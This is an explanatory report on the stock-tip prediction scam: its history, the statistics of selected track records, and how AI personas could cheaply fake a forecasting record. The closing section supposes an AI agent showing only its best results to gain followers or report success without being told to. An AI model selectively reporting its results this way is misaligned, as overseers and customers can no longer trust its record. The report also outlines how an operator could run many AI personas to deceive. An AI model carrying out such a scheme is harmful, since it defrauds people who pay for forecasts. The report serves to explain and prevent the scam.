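# Forecasting records faked with many identities: how the scam works and how to prevent it

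## How the stock-tip scam turns guesses into a perfect record

The stock-tip scam is a confidence trick that lets a swindler with no forecasting skill show some people a perfect record. The swindler sends contradictory predictions of the same event to different people, waits for the result, then repeats the process with only those who received the correct prediction. After several rounds, a few people have seen only correct predictions, and the swindler asks them to pay for the next one. Writers on probability also call it the prediction scam or the Baltimore stockbroker, and similar tricks appear in sports betting and fund management and on social media.

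The scam works because customers rely heavily on a forecaster's track record, meaning the past forecasts and outcomes that the forecaster offers as evidence of skill. Customers usually can't inspect a stock picker's model or a pundit's sources, but they can see whether the last ten calls came true. In the laboratory, people have paid for predictions of purely random events after watching only a short lucky streak.

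### Ten rounds and 1,024 addresses

Suppose a swindler has the addresses of 1,024 people and picks ten coming events, each with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a share index will close the week higher. Before the first event, the swindler predicts "yes" to 512 people and "no" to the other 512. Whatever the outcome, 512 people receive a correct forecast, and the swindler stops writing to the rest. Before the second event, 256 of the remaining people get a "yes" and 256 get a "no", so 256 people have then seen two correct forecasts. The list halves with each event until, after the tenth, one person remains who has received ten correct forecasts, each sent before the event.

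The scammer sends 2,046 letters in total, of which 1,023 are right and 1,023 are wrong. Anyone who could read them all would see at once that the predictions were no better than coin tosses, but the last recipient can read only the ten he was sent.

The scam is certain to produce a perfect record because the letters cover every possible combination of outcomes, though the swindler cannot know in advance which recipient will see it. Ten yes-or-no events can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. The halving procedure in effect assigns each address one of those 1,024 sequences at the start and drops the address at its first miss. For *n* events with *k* possible outcomes each, the swindler needs *kⁿ* addresses, however likely or unlikely the outcomes are. If a heavy underdog wins, half the list has a letter that predicted the upset, and those people will be more impressed than if the favorite had won.

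A swindler who wants paying customers, and not one astonished admirer, stops earlier. The best-known telling is by the mathematician John Allen Paulos in the book *Innumeracy* (1988), in a passage that Stojanovski, in *How to Recognize Online Scams*, quotes at length. Paulos's would-be adviser sends out 32,000 letters about a stock index, 16,000 predicting a rise and 16,000 a fall, and follows up only with the people who got the correct one. The list shrinks to 8,000 after two rounds and 4,000 after three. After six rounds 500 people have seen six straight correct predictions, and the adviser asks each of them for $500 to go on receiving the service. If they all pay, that comes to $250,000. (Paulos later told the story with larger numbers: in the Mail & Guardian version the first mailing is 64,000.)

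Each further round would make the run twice as improbable and leave half as many people to sell it to. It would also take another week, during which recipients might move house, lose interest or become suspicious. University of Calgary researchers pointed out in Virus Bulletin (2008) that e-mail removes the delay. The swindler sends each recipient one message with predictions for all the events, using a different combination for each person. With ten events and 1,024 e-mails, one person still ends up with a perfect list after a single mailing.

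### Where the story comes from

The oldest version anyone seems to have traced is fiction. Antony Ferry, a journalist in Quebec, published "The Strange Case of the Mail-Order Prophet" in the Canadian magazine *Maclean's* on April 15, 1954. CBS broadcast an adaptation, "Mail Order Prophet", as an episode of *Alfred Hitchcock Presents* on October 13, 1957. According to the summary of the short story in *The Hitchcock Project-Robert C. Dennis Part Sixteen* (Seabrook, 2016), an investment clerk starts getting letters from a stranger named J. Cristiani, who correctly predicts an election upset and then the result of a boxing match. After a series of correct predictions, the clerk sends Cristiani $200 for a stock tip, embezzles $15,000 from his employer to act on it, and makes $125,000. He learns only afterward, at the post office, that Cristiani is in jail for fraud and how the halving worked.

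Paulos doesn't say what happens to the 500 people who pay for a seventh prediction. In the television version, as van Maanen's *Letters from a clairvoyant* describes it, a postal inspector explains that Cristiani sent the last 125 customers arbitrary stock tips, hoping that at least one would make money so that he could ask the lucky winner for a final donation. Some victims of the scam will therefore make money on the tip they bought, as in the episode's happy ending, and they are the least likely to complain. At the end of the episode, the clerk's colleague remarks that the clerk will always believe Cristiani was a prophet.

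It is unclear where Ferry got the idea. His widow told van Maanen only that he and his colleagues had talked about it at the newspaper. Paulos told van Maanen that the scam came out of a chat with friends, one of whom had spent a lot of money on a useless stock newsletter. On another occasion, Paulos remembered a bare-bones version in an early book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, presumably *Elbow Room*, which has a "touting pyramid". The Baltimore setting appears to come from Frank Deford's novel *Cut 'n' Run* (1973), whose stockbroker predicts football games in several bars and never returns to the ones where he was wrong. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg then popularized the "Baltimore stockbroker" in *How Not to Be Wrong*. Several people may well have thought of the scam independently, since it only requires halving a list of addresses repeatedly.

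### Whether anyone has run it for money

There is no documented case of a swindler running the full scam for many rounds and collecting money at the end. Ellenberg, in *Betting On Math*, an extract from the book, says he often heard the parable told as a true story but found no evidence that it ever happened. escabeche (2012) asked users of the question-and-answer site Ask MetaFilter, in *Is this famous investment scam real or fiction?*, and received television episodes, popular mathematics books and an unqualified claim that football-tip sellers do it all the time, but no named case.

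One of the replies suggests a reason. A swindler who wants $100,000 a year from a $2,000 product has to make 50 sales. If the swindler first sends eight weeks of predictions, only one address in 256 gets eight correct ones, so the scam needs 12,800 names even if everyone who gets them buys, and 128,000 if one in ten does. Gathering names costs money, and nearly all of them go to waste. Paulos's figures are no better. Reaching the 500 takes 63,000 letters, so if one in ten buys, the adviser takes in about 40 cents a letter and has to pay for stamps and fancy stationery out of that, whereas lying about past successes is much cheaper.

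Touts, the people who sell betting tips, do run single rounds of the scam, which they call "double-siding". Sports Illustrated's *1-900-RIPOFFS* (1991) reported that a New York service, the Lombardi Sports Wire, sent one group of customers a letter urging them to back Pitt over Notre Dame in a blowout and another group a letter urging the reverse. Slate's *Slim Pickings* (2005) described touts selling both teams to two sets of callers, knowing that half would come away impressed. Harstad's *Odds and Ends* (2025) presents the full multi-round scheme as one of the best-known scams in the betting industry but names no tout who has run it. The Lombardi letters are the firmest evidence, but they concern only one game and don't show that anyone has carried a shrinking list through six or ten rounds.

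The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Sports Illustrated noted that bettors seldom reported touts, because most bettors were breaking the law by betting. People whom the swindler drops after a miss have only received a free tip that turned out wrong, so they have nothing to report. A small operator could have run the scam without leaving a trace.

The illusionist Derren Brown certainly ran the scam in full, for his television programme *The System*, which Channel 4 broadcast in Britain in February 2008. He sent a London woman anonymous tips for horse races, each a day ahead, and five in a row won. Shakeshaft gives the numbers in the episode guide *Derren Brown*. Brown had first contacted 7,776 people (6⁵) and divided them into six groups for a race with six runners, giving each group a different horse. The 1,296 people whose horse won went into the second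 race, 216 into the third, 36 into the fourth and 6 into the fifth, after which one woman still had a perfect run.

She borrowed money she could not afford to lose and gathered £4,000 for a sixth race, for which Brown had no system. The horse he tipped lost, but Brown then revealed that he had put her money on a different horse, and she left with £13,000. He offered refunds to the participants who had lost bets in the first four races. The programme was a demonstration, not a fraud, but it showed that the procedure works on real people over several weeks, because the woman kept raising her stakes on tips from someone whose name she did not know.

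### Three versions of the trick

Paulos's letters and Brown's e-mails are examples of the split-audience version, in which one forecaster privately sends different forecasts to different people and keeps writing only to those who received correct ones. This version depends on privacy, because two recipients who compare their letters can expose it, so it cannot run on a public website where everyone reads the same page.

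The many-names version gets around this. In this report, an identity is a name, account or wallet under which forecasts are recorded, and a controller is the person, firm or AI system that decides what one or more identities forecast and gains from their reputation. In the many-names version, one controller runs several identities with different forecasts and publicizes only the most successful. This can work even if every forecast is public. A controller with 1,024 accounts on a public forecasting site could give each a different sequence of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and one account would get all ten right. A visitor could read that account's entire history and find no errors, because they are all recorded under the other 1,023 names.

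Ellenberg's example is the incubation of mutual funds. An investment company privately starts many funds with different strategies, runs them for a while, closes the poor performers and opens the good ones to investors, with their excellent records. The company is the controller and each fund is an identity. The company may not intend to deceive anyone, and may sincerely believe that the surviving funds have better strategies. It also lacks full coverage, so a few dozen funds will usually include a lucky one, whereas the scam's 1,024 letters are certain to. The effect on investors is much the same. According to Ellenberg, incubated funds do not keep up their early performance once the public can buy them, and return about as much as the median fund.

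Tip sellers also use many names, though less systematically. Sports Illustrated found one man whose photograph appeared in advertisements as both "Mountain Man Obie" and "Mike Zimbo". It also described owners of several services who used one to sign up customers who had been losing with another. To the customer, this looks like leaving a bad forecaster for a better one, but both services have the same owner.

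In the hidden-forecasts version, a forecaster with a single identity and a single audience makes many sealed, private or deletable forecasts and reveals only the correct ones. The most famous instance dates from the World Cup final of July 13, 2014, when Germany beat Argentina with a goal by Mario Götze in the second half of extra time. A Twitter account named @FifNdhs, which claimed to be exposing corruption at FIFA, football's governing body, had tweeted that Germany would win, that there would be a goal in the second half of extra time, and that Götze would score. Pang (2014) reported in *Did A Twitter Account Really Predicted the Outcome of the 2014 FIFA World Cup Final?* that the tweets dated from nearly twelve hours before kickoff. The one about Götze drew some 74,000 retweets, and according to Stojanovski, the profile had more than 46,000 followers within a couple of hours of the match.

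The account had also tweeted that Argentina would win on penalties, that Toni Kroos would score and that Rodrigo Palacio would score, along with nearly every other possible outcome. It then deleted the predictions that were wrong. Maloy relays the method in *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud*. The scammer posts every outcome from a locked account, which strangers cannot read, deletes the wrong ones after the match, and then unlocks the account.

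Deleting wrong predictions makes the scam far easier, because the forecaster no longer has to cover every combination of answers. To guarantee ten correct answers to ten yes-or-no questions, the split-audience version takes 2,046 letters and the many-names version takes 1,024 accounts. Someone who can delete posts needs only 20, a "yes" and a "no" for each question, and then deletes the ten wrong ones. Brown did the equivalent on film in *The System*, which showed him tossing a coin and getting ten heads in a row. He had kept tossing for more than nine hours and showed only the last ten tosses.

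In all three versions, every forecast the victim sees can be genuine. The @FifNdhs tweets carried true timestamps, which Twitter did not let users alter, and the letters in Paulos's story arrive before the market moves. Ellenberg observes that the con artist never has to say anything false, because the victim draws the wrong conclusion from a true fact. The forecaster deceives by leaving out letters to other people, accounts under other names or deleted posts. Seeing these missing forecasts can expose the scam, whereas even a trustworthy date on a forecast cannot. @FifNdhs was exposed because somebody had taken a screenshot of the account before its wrong forecasts were deleted. That correction had little more than a thousand retweets when Pang wrote.

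## Calculating what a winning record proves

A person who guesses has a 1 in 2 chance of correctly calling an event with two equally likely outcomes. The chance of ten correct guesses in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If someone makes exactly ten calls under one name and gets them all right, luck is a poor explanation, and it is reasonable to suspect skill or inside information.

That reasoning assumes the record wasn't selected for being perfect. If a reader sees it only because it beat many others, the relevant figure is the chance that the best of all the records would look this good, which can be close to 100%.

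The odds of the events also matter, even for a forecaster with one identity. If favorites win nine times in ten, someone who always backs the favorite has about a 35% chance of picking ten winners in a row.

### How long a perfect record has to be

Suppose *N* identities each guess at ten even-odds events, independently of one another. Each identity has a 1/1024 chance of a perfect record, so the chance that all *N* fail to get one is (1 − 1/1024)ᴺ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/1024)ᴺ, which is about 63% for *N* = 1,024.

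The chance falls short of 100% because uncoordinated guessers duplicate one another's answers. On average, 1,024 of them produce one perfect record, but there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. A controller who gives each of 1,024 accounts a different sequence of answers is certain to get exactly one perfect record. Without coordination, even a 99% chance of at least one would require 4,714 guessers.

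How long should a perfect record be before a reader takes it seriously? The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For *N* guessers and *n* even-odds events, the chance of any perfect record is therefore at most *N* × 2⁻ⁿ. A reader who will accept a false-alarm chance of *a* needs *N* × 2⁻ⁿ ≤ *a*, which rearranges to

*n* ≥ log₂(*N*/*a*).

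For a single identity and *a* = 1%, this gives 7 calls. For a million identities, it gives log₂(100,000,000) ≈ 26.6, so 27 calls. Doubling the number of identities adds only one call, and multiplying it by a thousand adds about ten. Statisticians call this adjustment the Bonferroni correction. Coordinating the accounts can't raise the chance of a perfect record above the bound. If a controller gives *N* accounts different sequences, the chance that one of them is perfect is exactly *N*/2ⁿ, until the accounts cover all 2ⁿ possible sequences.

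The bound depends on each event having close to even odds. If each has a 90% favorite, a controller with a million accounts can cover the million most likely sequences, which are those with the fewest upsets. A record then has to be about 102 calls long to be safe.

It also protects only against controllers with no skill. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes the split-audience version and advises investors to demand a run too long to fake profitably. The paper adds that a mediocre manager who uses the scheme to look better may still be able to produce a run too long for an unskilled one to fake.

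A forecaster who is right 60% of the time on even-odds events can enter best guesses for ten of them under one account, then open further accounts that change one, two, three or four of the answers in every possible combination. That takes 386 accounts in total, and one of them will be perfect if the original guesses contained no more than four errors, which happens 63% of the time. Blind guessers need 1,024 accounts for the same chance. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time needs only 56 accounts for a 68% chance.

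### Records with some mistakes

Most real track records include some wrong forecasts, and selection inflates these records too. On 100 even-odds events, a guesser gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5. A particular guesser has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of getting 66 or more right, but if 1,000 people guess, the best gets about 66 right on average.

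The reason is that 1,000 guessers give chance 1,000 opportunities to produce an extreme score. In a bell curve, one draw in 1,000 falls more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average, so the best of 1,000 draws should be somewhere around there. Its average is slightly higher, because the best draw occasionally lands much further out. Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the average of the highest of *N* independent scores, in standard deviations above the mean:

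(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*)).

Here γ is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(*x*) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share *x* of draws fall. For *N* = 1,000, the two points are 3.09 and 3.38, and the formula gives about 3.26. Multiplying by 5 and adding 50 gives 66.3 correct calls.

The result grows slowly with *N* because the tail of a bell curve thins out very fast, and it is always below √(2 ln *N*). A controller with a million guessing accounts gets a best score of only about 74.

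| Identities that guess | Perfect run needed for a 1% false-alarm chance | Average best score on 100 events | Score on 100 events needed for a 1% false-alarm chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 50 | 63 |
| 10 | 10 | 58 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 66 | 72 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 | 74 | 78 |

As the third column implies, the luckiest of 1,000 guessers will usually look better than an honest forecaster who can call even-odds events 60% of the time, since that forecaster will get only about 60 out of 100 right. A longer record fixes this, because the spread in a guesser's hit rate shrinks with the square root of the number of events. The best of 1,000 guessers falls to a 60% hit rate after about 270 events. With a million guessers, that takes about 590 events.

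A controller can do slightly better by making the accounts disagree on purpose. If two accounts give opposite answers to every question, the better one scores 54 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for the better of two independent guessers. But a thousand accounts that make nearly the same forecasts amount to only a few separate tries. Bailey and colleagues note that their formula assumes independent trials, so it is conservative when the trials resemble one another.

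Forecasts stated as probabilities need a different score, but luck affects it in much the same way. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always off by ten percentage points. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of getting the better score over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

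For events near even odds, the ten-point error worsens the score by 0.01 per question on average, while luck shifts the difference between the two scores by about 0.1 per question. Over *n* questions, the expected gap is 0.01*n* and the standard deviation due to luck is about 0.1√*n*, so the better forecaster's expected lead is √*n*/10 standard deviations. That is one standard deviation after 100 questions and two after 400. If 1,000 forecasters are all off by ten points, it takes about 1,800 questions to reduce the chance that any of them beats the perfect forecaster to 1%. For a single such forecaster, it takes about 540.

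The same inflation appears outside forecasting. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment with two identical copies of one model, entered under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an uncertainty of about 20 points, so the gap was noise. But a company that could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model. The paper also reports that Meta was testing 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

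Finance has the most developed correction. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, its average return above a safe asset divided by the variability of that return. The deflated Sharpe ratio compares a strategy's Sharpe ratio with the one expected from the best of *N* worthless strategies. Gencay (2026) applied it in *What survives honest evaluation?* to an AI agent's search for stock-trading strategies, with all 102 trials logged.

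The agent's best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks. After 102 trials, the best strategy would be expected to reach 1.21 even if all of them were worthless. The agent's strategy beat that benchmark with only 86% confidence, below the 95% the test required. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the agent had never seen, the strategy's ratio fell to 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the stocks. An investor who saw only the 1.69 could not have anticipated this drop.

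### What the last recipient should believe

Someone who receives ten letters from a stranger, each with a correct prediction, doesn't know whether the sender is skilled or running a scam. The recipient has to weigh both how common each kind of sender is and how well each explains the letters.

Bayes' rule gives the method. Multiply the odds before the evidence by the ratio of the chances that each explanation gave to the evidence. If honest forecasters are right with probability *p* on each even-odds event, the odds of skill against scam after *n* correct letters are

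(honest forecasters × recipients of each × *p*ⁿ) to (scam campaigns × recipients of each × 2⁻ⁿ).

Suppose there is one honest forecaster, whose predictions are each correct with probability 0.6, for every 1,000 scam campaigns, and each writes to 1,024 people. The scam campaigns leave 1,000 people with ten correct letters, one per campaign. The honest forecaster sends everyone the same letters, and all ten are correct with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so on average about 6 people get ten correct letters from the honest forecaster. Receiving ten correct letters therefore raises the odds that the sender is honest from 0.001 to about 0.006, and the recipient should still be more than 99% sure that the letters are a scam.

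The letters count slightly in the sender's favor. A given address in a scam has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten correct letters, and an honest forecaster who is right 60% of the time is about six times as likely to send ten correct ones. But the odds that the sender is honest were so low to begin with that they remain very low after being multiplied by six. It would take 38 correct letters in a row to bring the odds to even, and a swindler would need 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, addresses to be sure of producing that run.

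Assuming a more accurate honest sender raises the odds less than one might expect. If the honest sender is right 90% of the time, ten correct letters raise the odds that the sender is honest from 0.001 to about 0.36. Even if the honest sender is never wrong, perhaps because of inside information, the odds reach only about even.

This calculation assumes one honest forecaster per 1,000 campaigns. Participants in a LessWrong forum discussion, *Is Bayesianism susceptible to the mail order prophet scam*, mostly relied on a similar judgment. They argued that nearly all unsolicited letters of this kind are scams, so a few correct predictions shouldn't change a sensible reader's mind. The person who started the thread objected that this assumes the reader already knows about scams, and that someone who had never heard of the trick would have no other explanation to weigh against skill.

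One reply was that even an inexperienced reader should allow for being fooled in some unknown way. The arithmetic supports this. An unskilled stranger who sends everyone the same guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of sending a particular person ten correct letters, the same chance as someone using the halving procedure. So the recipient doesn't need to understand that procedure, only to have a realistic idea of how many people who send predictions have no skill. The objection is still partly right, because a sheltered person may badly misjudge that number.

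A perfect record is also unusual for an honest forecaster. One who is right 60% of the time has a more than 99% chance of making at least one mistake in ten calls, and presumably keeps writing afterward. Seven correct letters and three wrong ones would rule out the standard scam, in which the letters stop after a mistake, although a more patient swindler could produce the same record by continuing to send letters after a few wrong predictions.

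### What everyone else should believe

Now suppose the recipient shows the ten letters on television, or a controller advertises the one perfect account out of 1,024. The audience learns only that someone has a perfect record, because they would have heard about whichever record was perfect.

Under full coverage, the scammer's identities make every possible sequence of predictions, so one of them is certain to have a perfect record. A single honest forecaster who is right with probability *p* = 0.6 each time has a 0.6¹⁰ chance of getting ten out of ten, or about 1 in 165. A perfect record is therefore about 165 times as likely to come out of a scam as from an honest forecaster. If scams outnumber honest forecasters by 1,000 to 1, the odds that a perfect record comes from a scam are about 165,000 to 1.

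No amount of skill reverses this. A better forecaster is more likely to have a perfect record, but the chance can't exceed 100%, which the scam already reaches with full coverage. At best, a publicized perfect record leaves the odds of an honest forecaster versus a full-coverage scam unchanged.

The recipient and the television audience can correctly draw different conclusions from the same letters. For the recipient, the letters favor honesty by about 6 to 1, but for the audience they favor the scam by 165 to 1. The ratios differ by a factor of 1,024 because the recipient was at one particular address, while the audience would have seen any winner.

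A winning record can also mislead without any fraud. On a site with 1,000 honest and independent forecasters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least one gets ten out of ten is 99.8%. If the site features that person on its front page, readers learn almost nothing about whether he or she is better than the other 999.

### The inverse gambler's fallacy

Philosophers have argued for decades about the difference between "I received this" and "someone received this", mostly in debates about cosmology. The physical constants of our universe seem to lie in the narrow range that permits life. Some people take this as evidence that there are many universes with different constants, because with enough of them, at least one was likely to permit life.

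The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *The inverse gambler's fallacy* (1987), objected to a version of this argument that relied on a long sequence of universes. He compared it to the reasoning of a gambler who walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that the dice must have been rolling for a long time. This reasoning is mistaken because earlier rolls don't affect this one. In 2000, Roger White extended the objection to universes that exist side by side, arguing that the existence of other universes doesn't make it any more likely that *this* one permits life.

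The main reply is that the conclusion depends on how the observer came to see the evidence. *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* (Bradley 2009) illustrates this with an urn that holds one ball if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Each ball is equally likely to be big or small. If any ball can come out, the chance of getting a small one is 1/2 either way, so seeing a small ball is no evidence about the number of balls. If the urn's opening lets only small balls through, the chance that one comes out is 1/2 when the urn holds one ball and 3/4 when it holds two, so seeing a small ball raises the probability of two balls from 50% to 60%.

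Bradley's dice examples match the ways in which a reader can meet a forecasting record:

- In Hacking's case, the gambler walks in and sees whichever roll comes next. This is like choosing an account at random before looking at its history. If the account turns out to be perfect, that is no evidence about how many others exist.
- In a case from P. J. McGrath, someone is asleep and a helper wakes them only for a double six. Waking up is then good evidence of many rolls. This is the position of people who see an advertised winner.
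- In White's case, each sleeper has a partner with a separate pair of dice, and wakes only if that partner rolls a double six. Other people's dice make no difference to whether a given sleeper wakes. The last recipient of the stock letters is in this position.

Bradley adds a case in which a million people could take part, but only one does if there is a single roll. Anyone who takes part therefore has evidence of many rolls, even before learning the result of their own. The size of the mailing list plays the same role in the letter scam, so the odds for a private recipient include the number of recipients. If scammers write to 100 times as many people as honest forecasters do, the first letter is already evidence of a scam, and the odds that the sender is honest after ten correct letters fall from 0.006 to 0.00006.

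Philosophers haven't settled the cosmological question. *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) accepts that the fallacy is real but denies that arguments for many universes commit it, while *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015) holds that Hacking's criticism still stands. They disagree mainly about which dice game our universe resembles, for instance whether we could have existed in a different universe. The question is much easier to answer for a forecasting record, because a reader can often find out who chose the record and why.

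### When nobody knows the number of identities

A reader usually can't see *N*. Bailey and colleagues conclude that if researchers don't report how many strategies they tried, no one can assess the risk that the winner was a fluke. A similar problem affects p-values, which measure how likely chance alone is to produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2017), from the American Statistical Association, says that running many analyses and reporting only the successful ones leaves the p-values "essentially uninterpretable". The same applies to the figure of 1 in 1,024 for ten correct calls, which is a p-value.

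A reader can still reverse the calculation and ask how many identities it would take for luck to explain the record. For a perfect run of *n* even-odds calls, the false-alarm chance stays below *a* only if the number of identities, *N*, is at most *a* × 2ⁿ. With *a* = 1%, ten correct calls are convincing only if the controller had no more than 10 identities. The limit rises to about 10,000 identities for twenty correct calls and about 10 million for thirty. For a score of 66 out of 100 the limit is 11 identities, and for 80 out of 100 it is about 18 million.

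The reader can then judge whether anyone would have created that many identities, which depends on how hard or expensive they are to create. A run of ten correct forecasts on a site with free accounts proves almost nothing, but a run of thirty would be hard to explain by guessing even there. A run between those lengths is a reason to test the forecaster on new questions.

The count has to include identities the controller abandoned. Suppose a controller with full coverage deletes each of the 1,024 accounts at its first mistake. After ten events, one account remains. A visitor who counts only the surviving accounts gets *N* = 1 and concludes that the chance of a fluke was 1 in 1,024, although a perfect survivor was guaranteed. Half of the accounts lasted only one forecast, but they still count because each would have become the advertised winner if events had matched its planned forecasts.

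The same reasoning applies to anything else the controller could have advertised. A single guesser who makes 1,000 even-odds calls has about a 38% chance of getting ten in a row right at some point, and can then present the start of that streak as the start of the record. Each possible starting date is another chance at a perfect run, even with only one account.

How much the abandoned attempts matter depends on how many there were. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of automated trading strategies, had logged 545 trials when it evaluated its preregistered strategies and 1,620 after a further round of exploration. It judged the exploratory strategies against all 1,620. By the formula for the best of *N* scores, the increase raises the bar from about 3.1 standard deviations to 3.4. Leaving out two-thirds of the attempts would therefore have been a modest error, whereas counting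 only one survivor would have put the bar at zero.

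## How AI systems could build a record this way

Someone who runs 1,000 forecasting accounts by hand has to invent a name and a writing style for each one and remember what each has said. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can do most of that work for about a dollar per account.

### From one model to a thousand forecasters

Anyone with an account at an AI company can start many instances, or running copies, of the same AI model, and they won't all give the same answer. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word at random from the likely candidates, so one instance may put the chance of an event at 55% and another at 70%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, found that taking a single answer per question gave highly variable results, even when averaged over 1,610 questions.

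A controller can widen these differences. It might instruct one instance to reason from historical frequencies and another to look for reasons why the consensus is wrong. One might search the news while another sees only market prices, and some might run on older versions of the model or on rival companies' models. Each instance also gets a persona, with a name and a character, such as a retired shipping broker who distrusts central banks. Under that persona's account, the instance posts forecasts with a paragraph of reasoning and replies to comments. When the results come in, the controller advertises the persona with the best record and lets the others stop posting.

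A swindler who varies only the persona given to a language model gets few separate chances at a winning record, because the forecasts are too similar. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) gave a model more than 2,000 personas and had it answer 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The personas made the forecasts no more accurate, and the answers clustered much more tightly than those of the human panel.

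Other methods spread the forecasts out more. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), giving each agent a different part of the evidence keeps them from herding. Telling agents what to believe also seems to work. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given a prior belief before a data analysis reached conclusions that leaned toward it, though nobody asked them for a particular result. A controller could therefore tell half the personas that they expect a recession and the other half that they don't.

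The surest way to cover every possible set of answers is for the controller to assign the forecasts instead of asking the model for them. The controller numbers the accounts from 0 to 1,023, writes each number as ten binary digits, and reads the digits as answers to ten questions, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. Account 413 is 0110011101, so its answers are no, yes, yes, no, no, yes, yes, yes, no, yes. The model only has to write a plausible argument for each answer.

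A short script could post the bare answers without any AI. But 1,024 accounts that post only "yes" and "no" look fake, and a visitor who finds the winning account will want to know the reasoning behind its forecasts. Before language models, a person had to write those explanations, but now a model can generate them.

AI also gives the controller some real forecasting skill. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes the top AI forecasting systems as approaching skilled human forecasters on tournament-style questions. A controller with real skill needs far fewer accounts than one who guesses blindly, as calculated earlier.

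### What a thousand personas cost

Suppose 1,000 personas each forecast 100 questions, for a total of 100,000 forecasts. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Assume that for each forecast the model reads 3,000 tokens (the persona, the question and some background) and writes 1,000 (its reasoning and a short post). The total is then 300 million tokens of input and 100 million of output.

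Zvi Mowshowitz listed the prices of several leading models in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* in July 2026, when OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family. Claude Opus and Claude Fable are Anthropic's models.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $300 | $600 | $900 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $750 | $1,500 | $2,250 |
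| Claude Opus | $5 / $25 | $1,500 | $2,500 | $4,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $1,500 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Claude Fable | $10 / $50 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |

On the cheapest model, each forecast costs 0.9 cents, far less than a stamp for one of Paulos's letters. A controller who wants only a perfect run of ten can stop after ten even-odds questions, which costs $90 for 1,000 accounts. If each account submits a different set of answers, there is a 98% chance that one of them gets all ten right.

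The total depends heavily on the assumed number of tokens. A swindler could save money by researching each question once and sharing the notes among all 1,000 personas. Fable could research all 100 questions for $75, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 5,000 for each. Luna could then write 100,000 short posts from those notes for $200, reading 800 tokens and writing 200 for each. If every persona instead repeated the research for each forecast, the bill would be $8,000 on Luna or $75,000 on Fable.

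These prices will probably soon look high. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Large companies already routinely run many instances together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had worked together on one famous mathematics problem.

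This sum leaves out the cost of the accounts. A forecasting site may ask for a phone number or an identity document, and a prediction market requires money to bet with. Because the writing costs so little, these requirements make up most of the cost of a fake forecaster.

### Honest uses of many instances

Most people who ask a model the same question many times want a better forecast. The system in *AIA Forecaster*, for example, combines ten forecasts per question into one.

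Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose two instances forecast 100% and 0%. Whatever happens, one gets a Brier score of 0 and the other gets 1, for an average of 0.5. The average of their forecasts, 50%, scores 0.25. In general, the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts, which is 0.25 in this example.

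This is why honest forecasters also want their instances to disagree. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of samples among five models. With five samples, the best mix took two from one model, one from each of three others and none from the fifth. The survey of forecasting agents similarly reports that deliberation improved accuracy among different models but not among copies of one model.

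An honest forecaster and a swindler might therefore run the same 1,000 instances with the same prompts. The honest forecaster combines the answers into a single number before the event and publishes it, and that number counts whether or not it proves accurate. The swindler publishes all the answers separately, then chooses which to show after the event.

An honest team can still select a misleading score without meaning to. If it tries 40 ways of averaging forecasts on last year's questions and announces the one with the best score, that score will overstate how well the method works.

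### Who picks the winner

With AI forecasters, the selection could come from at least four sources. One is a human operator who runs 1,000 personas and advertises the best. This is the many-names version of the scam, with AI replacing the stamps and stationery, and the operator clearly intends to deceive. Current models could do this job, though this is an inference from their abilities and prices. Every part of it is ordinary work for them.

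A developer may instead build several versions of a system, test them all and announce the one that scored highest. Developers have to choose somehow, and most presumably believe that the highest-scoring version is the best. The announcement is misleading if it doesn't say how many versions were tested.

An AI agent, a system that works toward a goal over many steps, can also choose which results to show. If its goal is to sell subscriptions, gain followers or report a success, showing only its best results will often help. It may do this without being told to mislead anyone, and it can be hard to tell whether it meant to.

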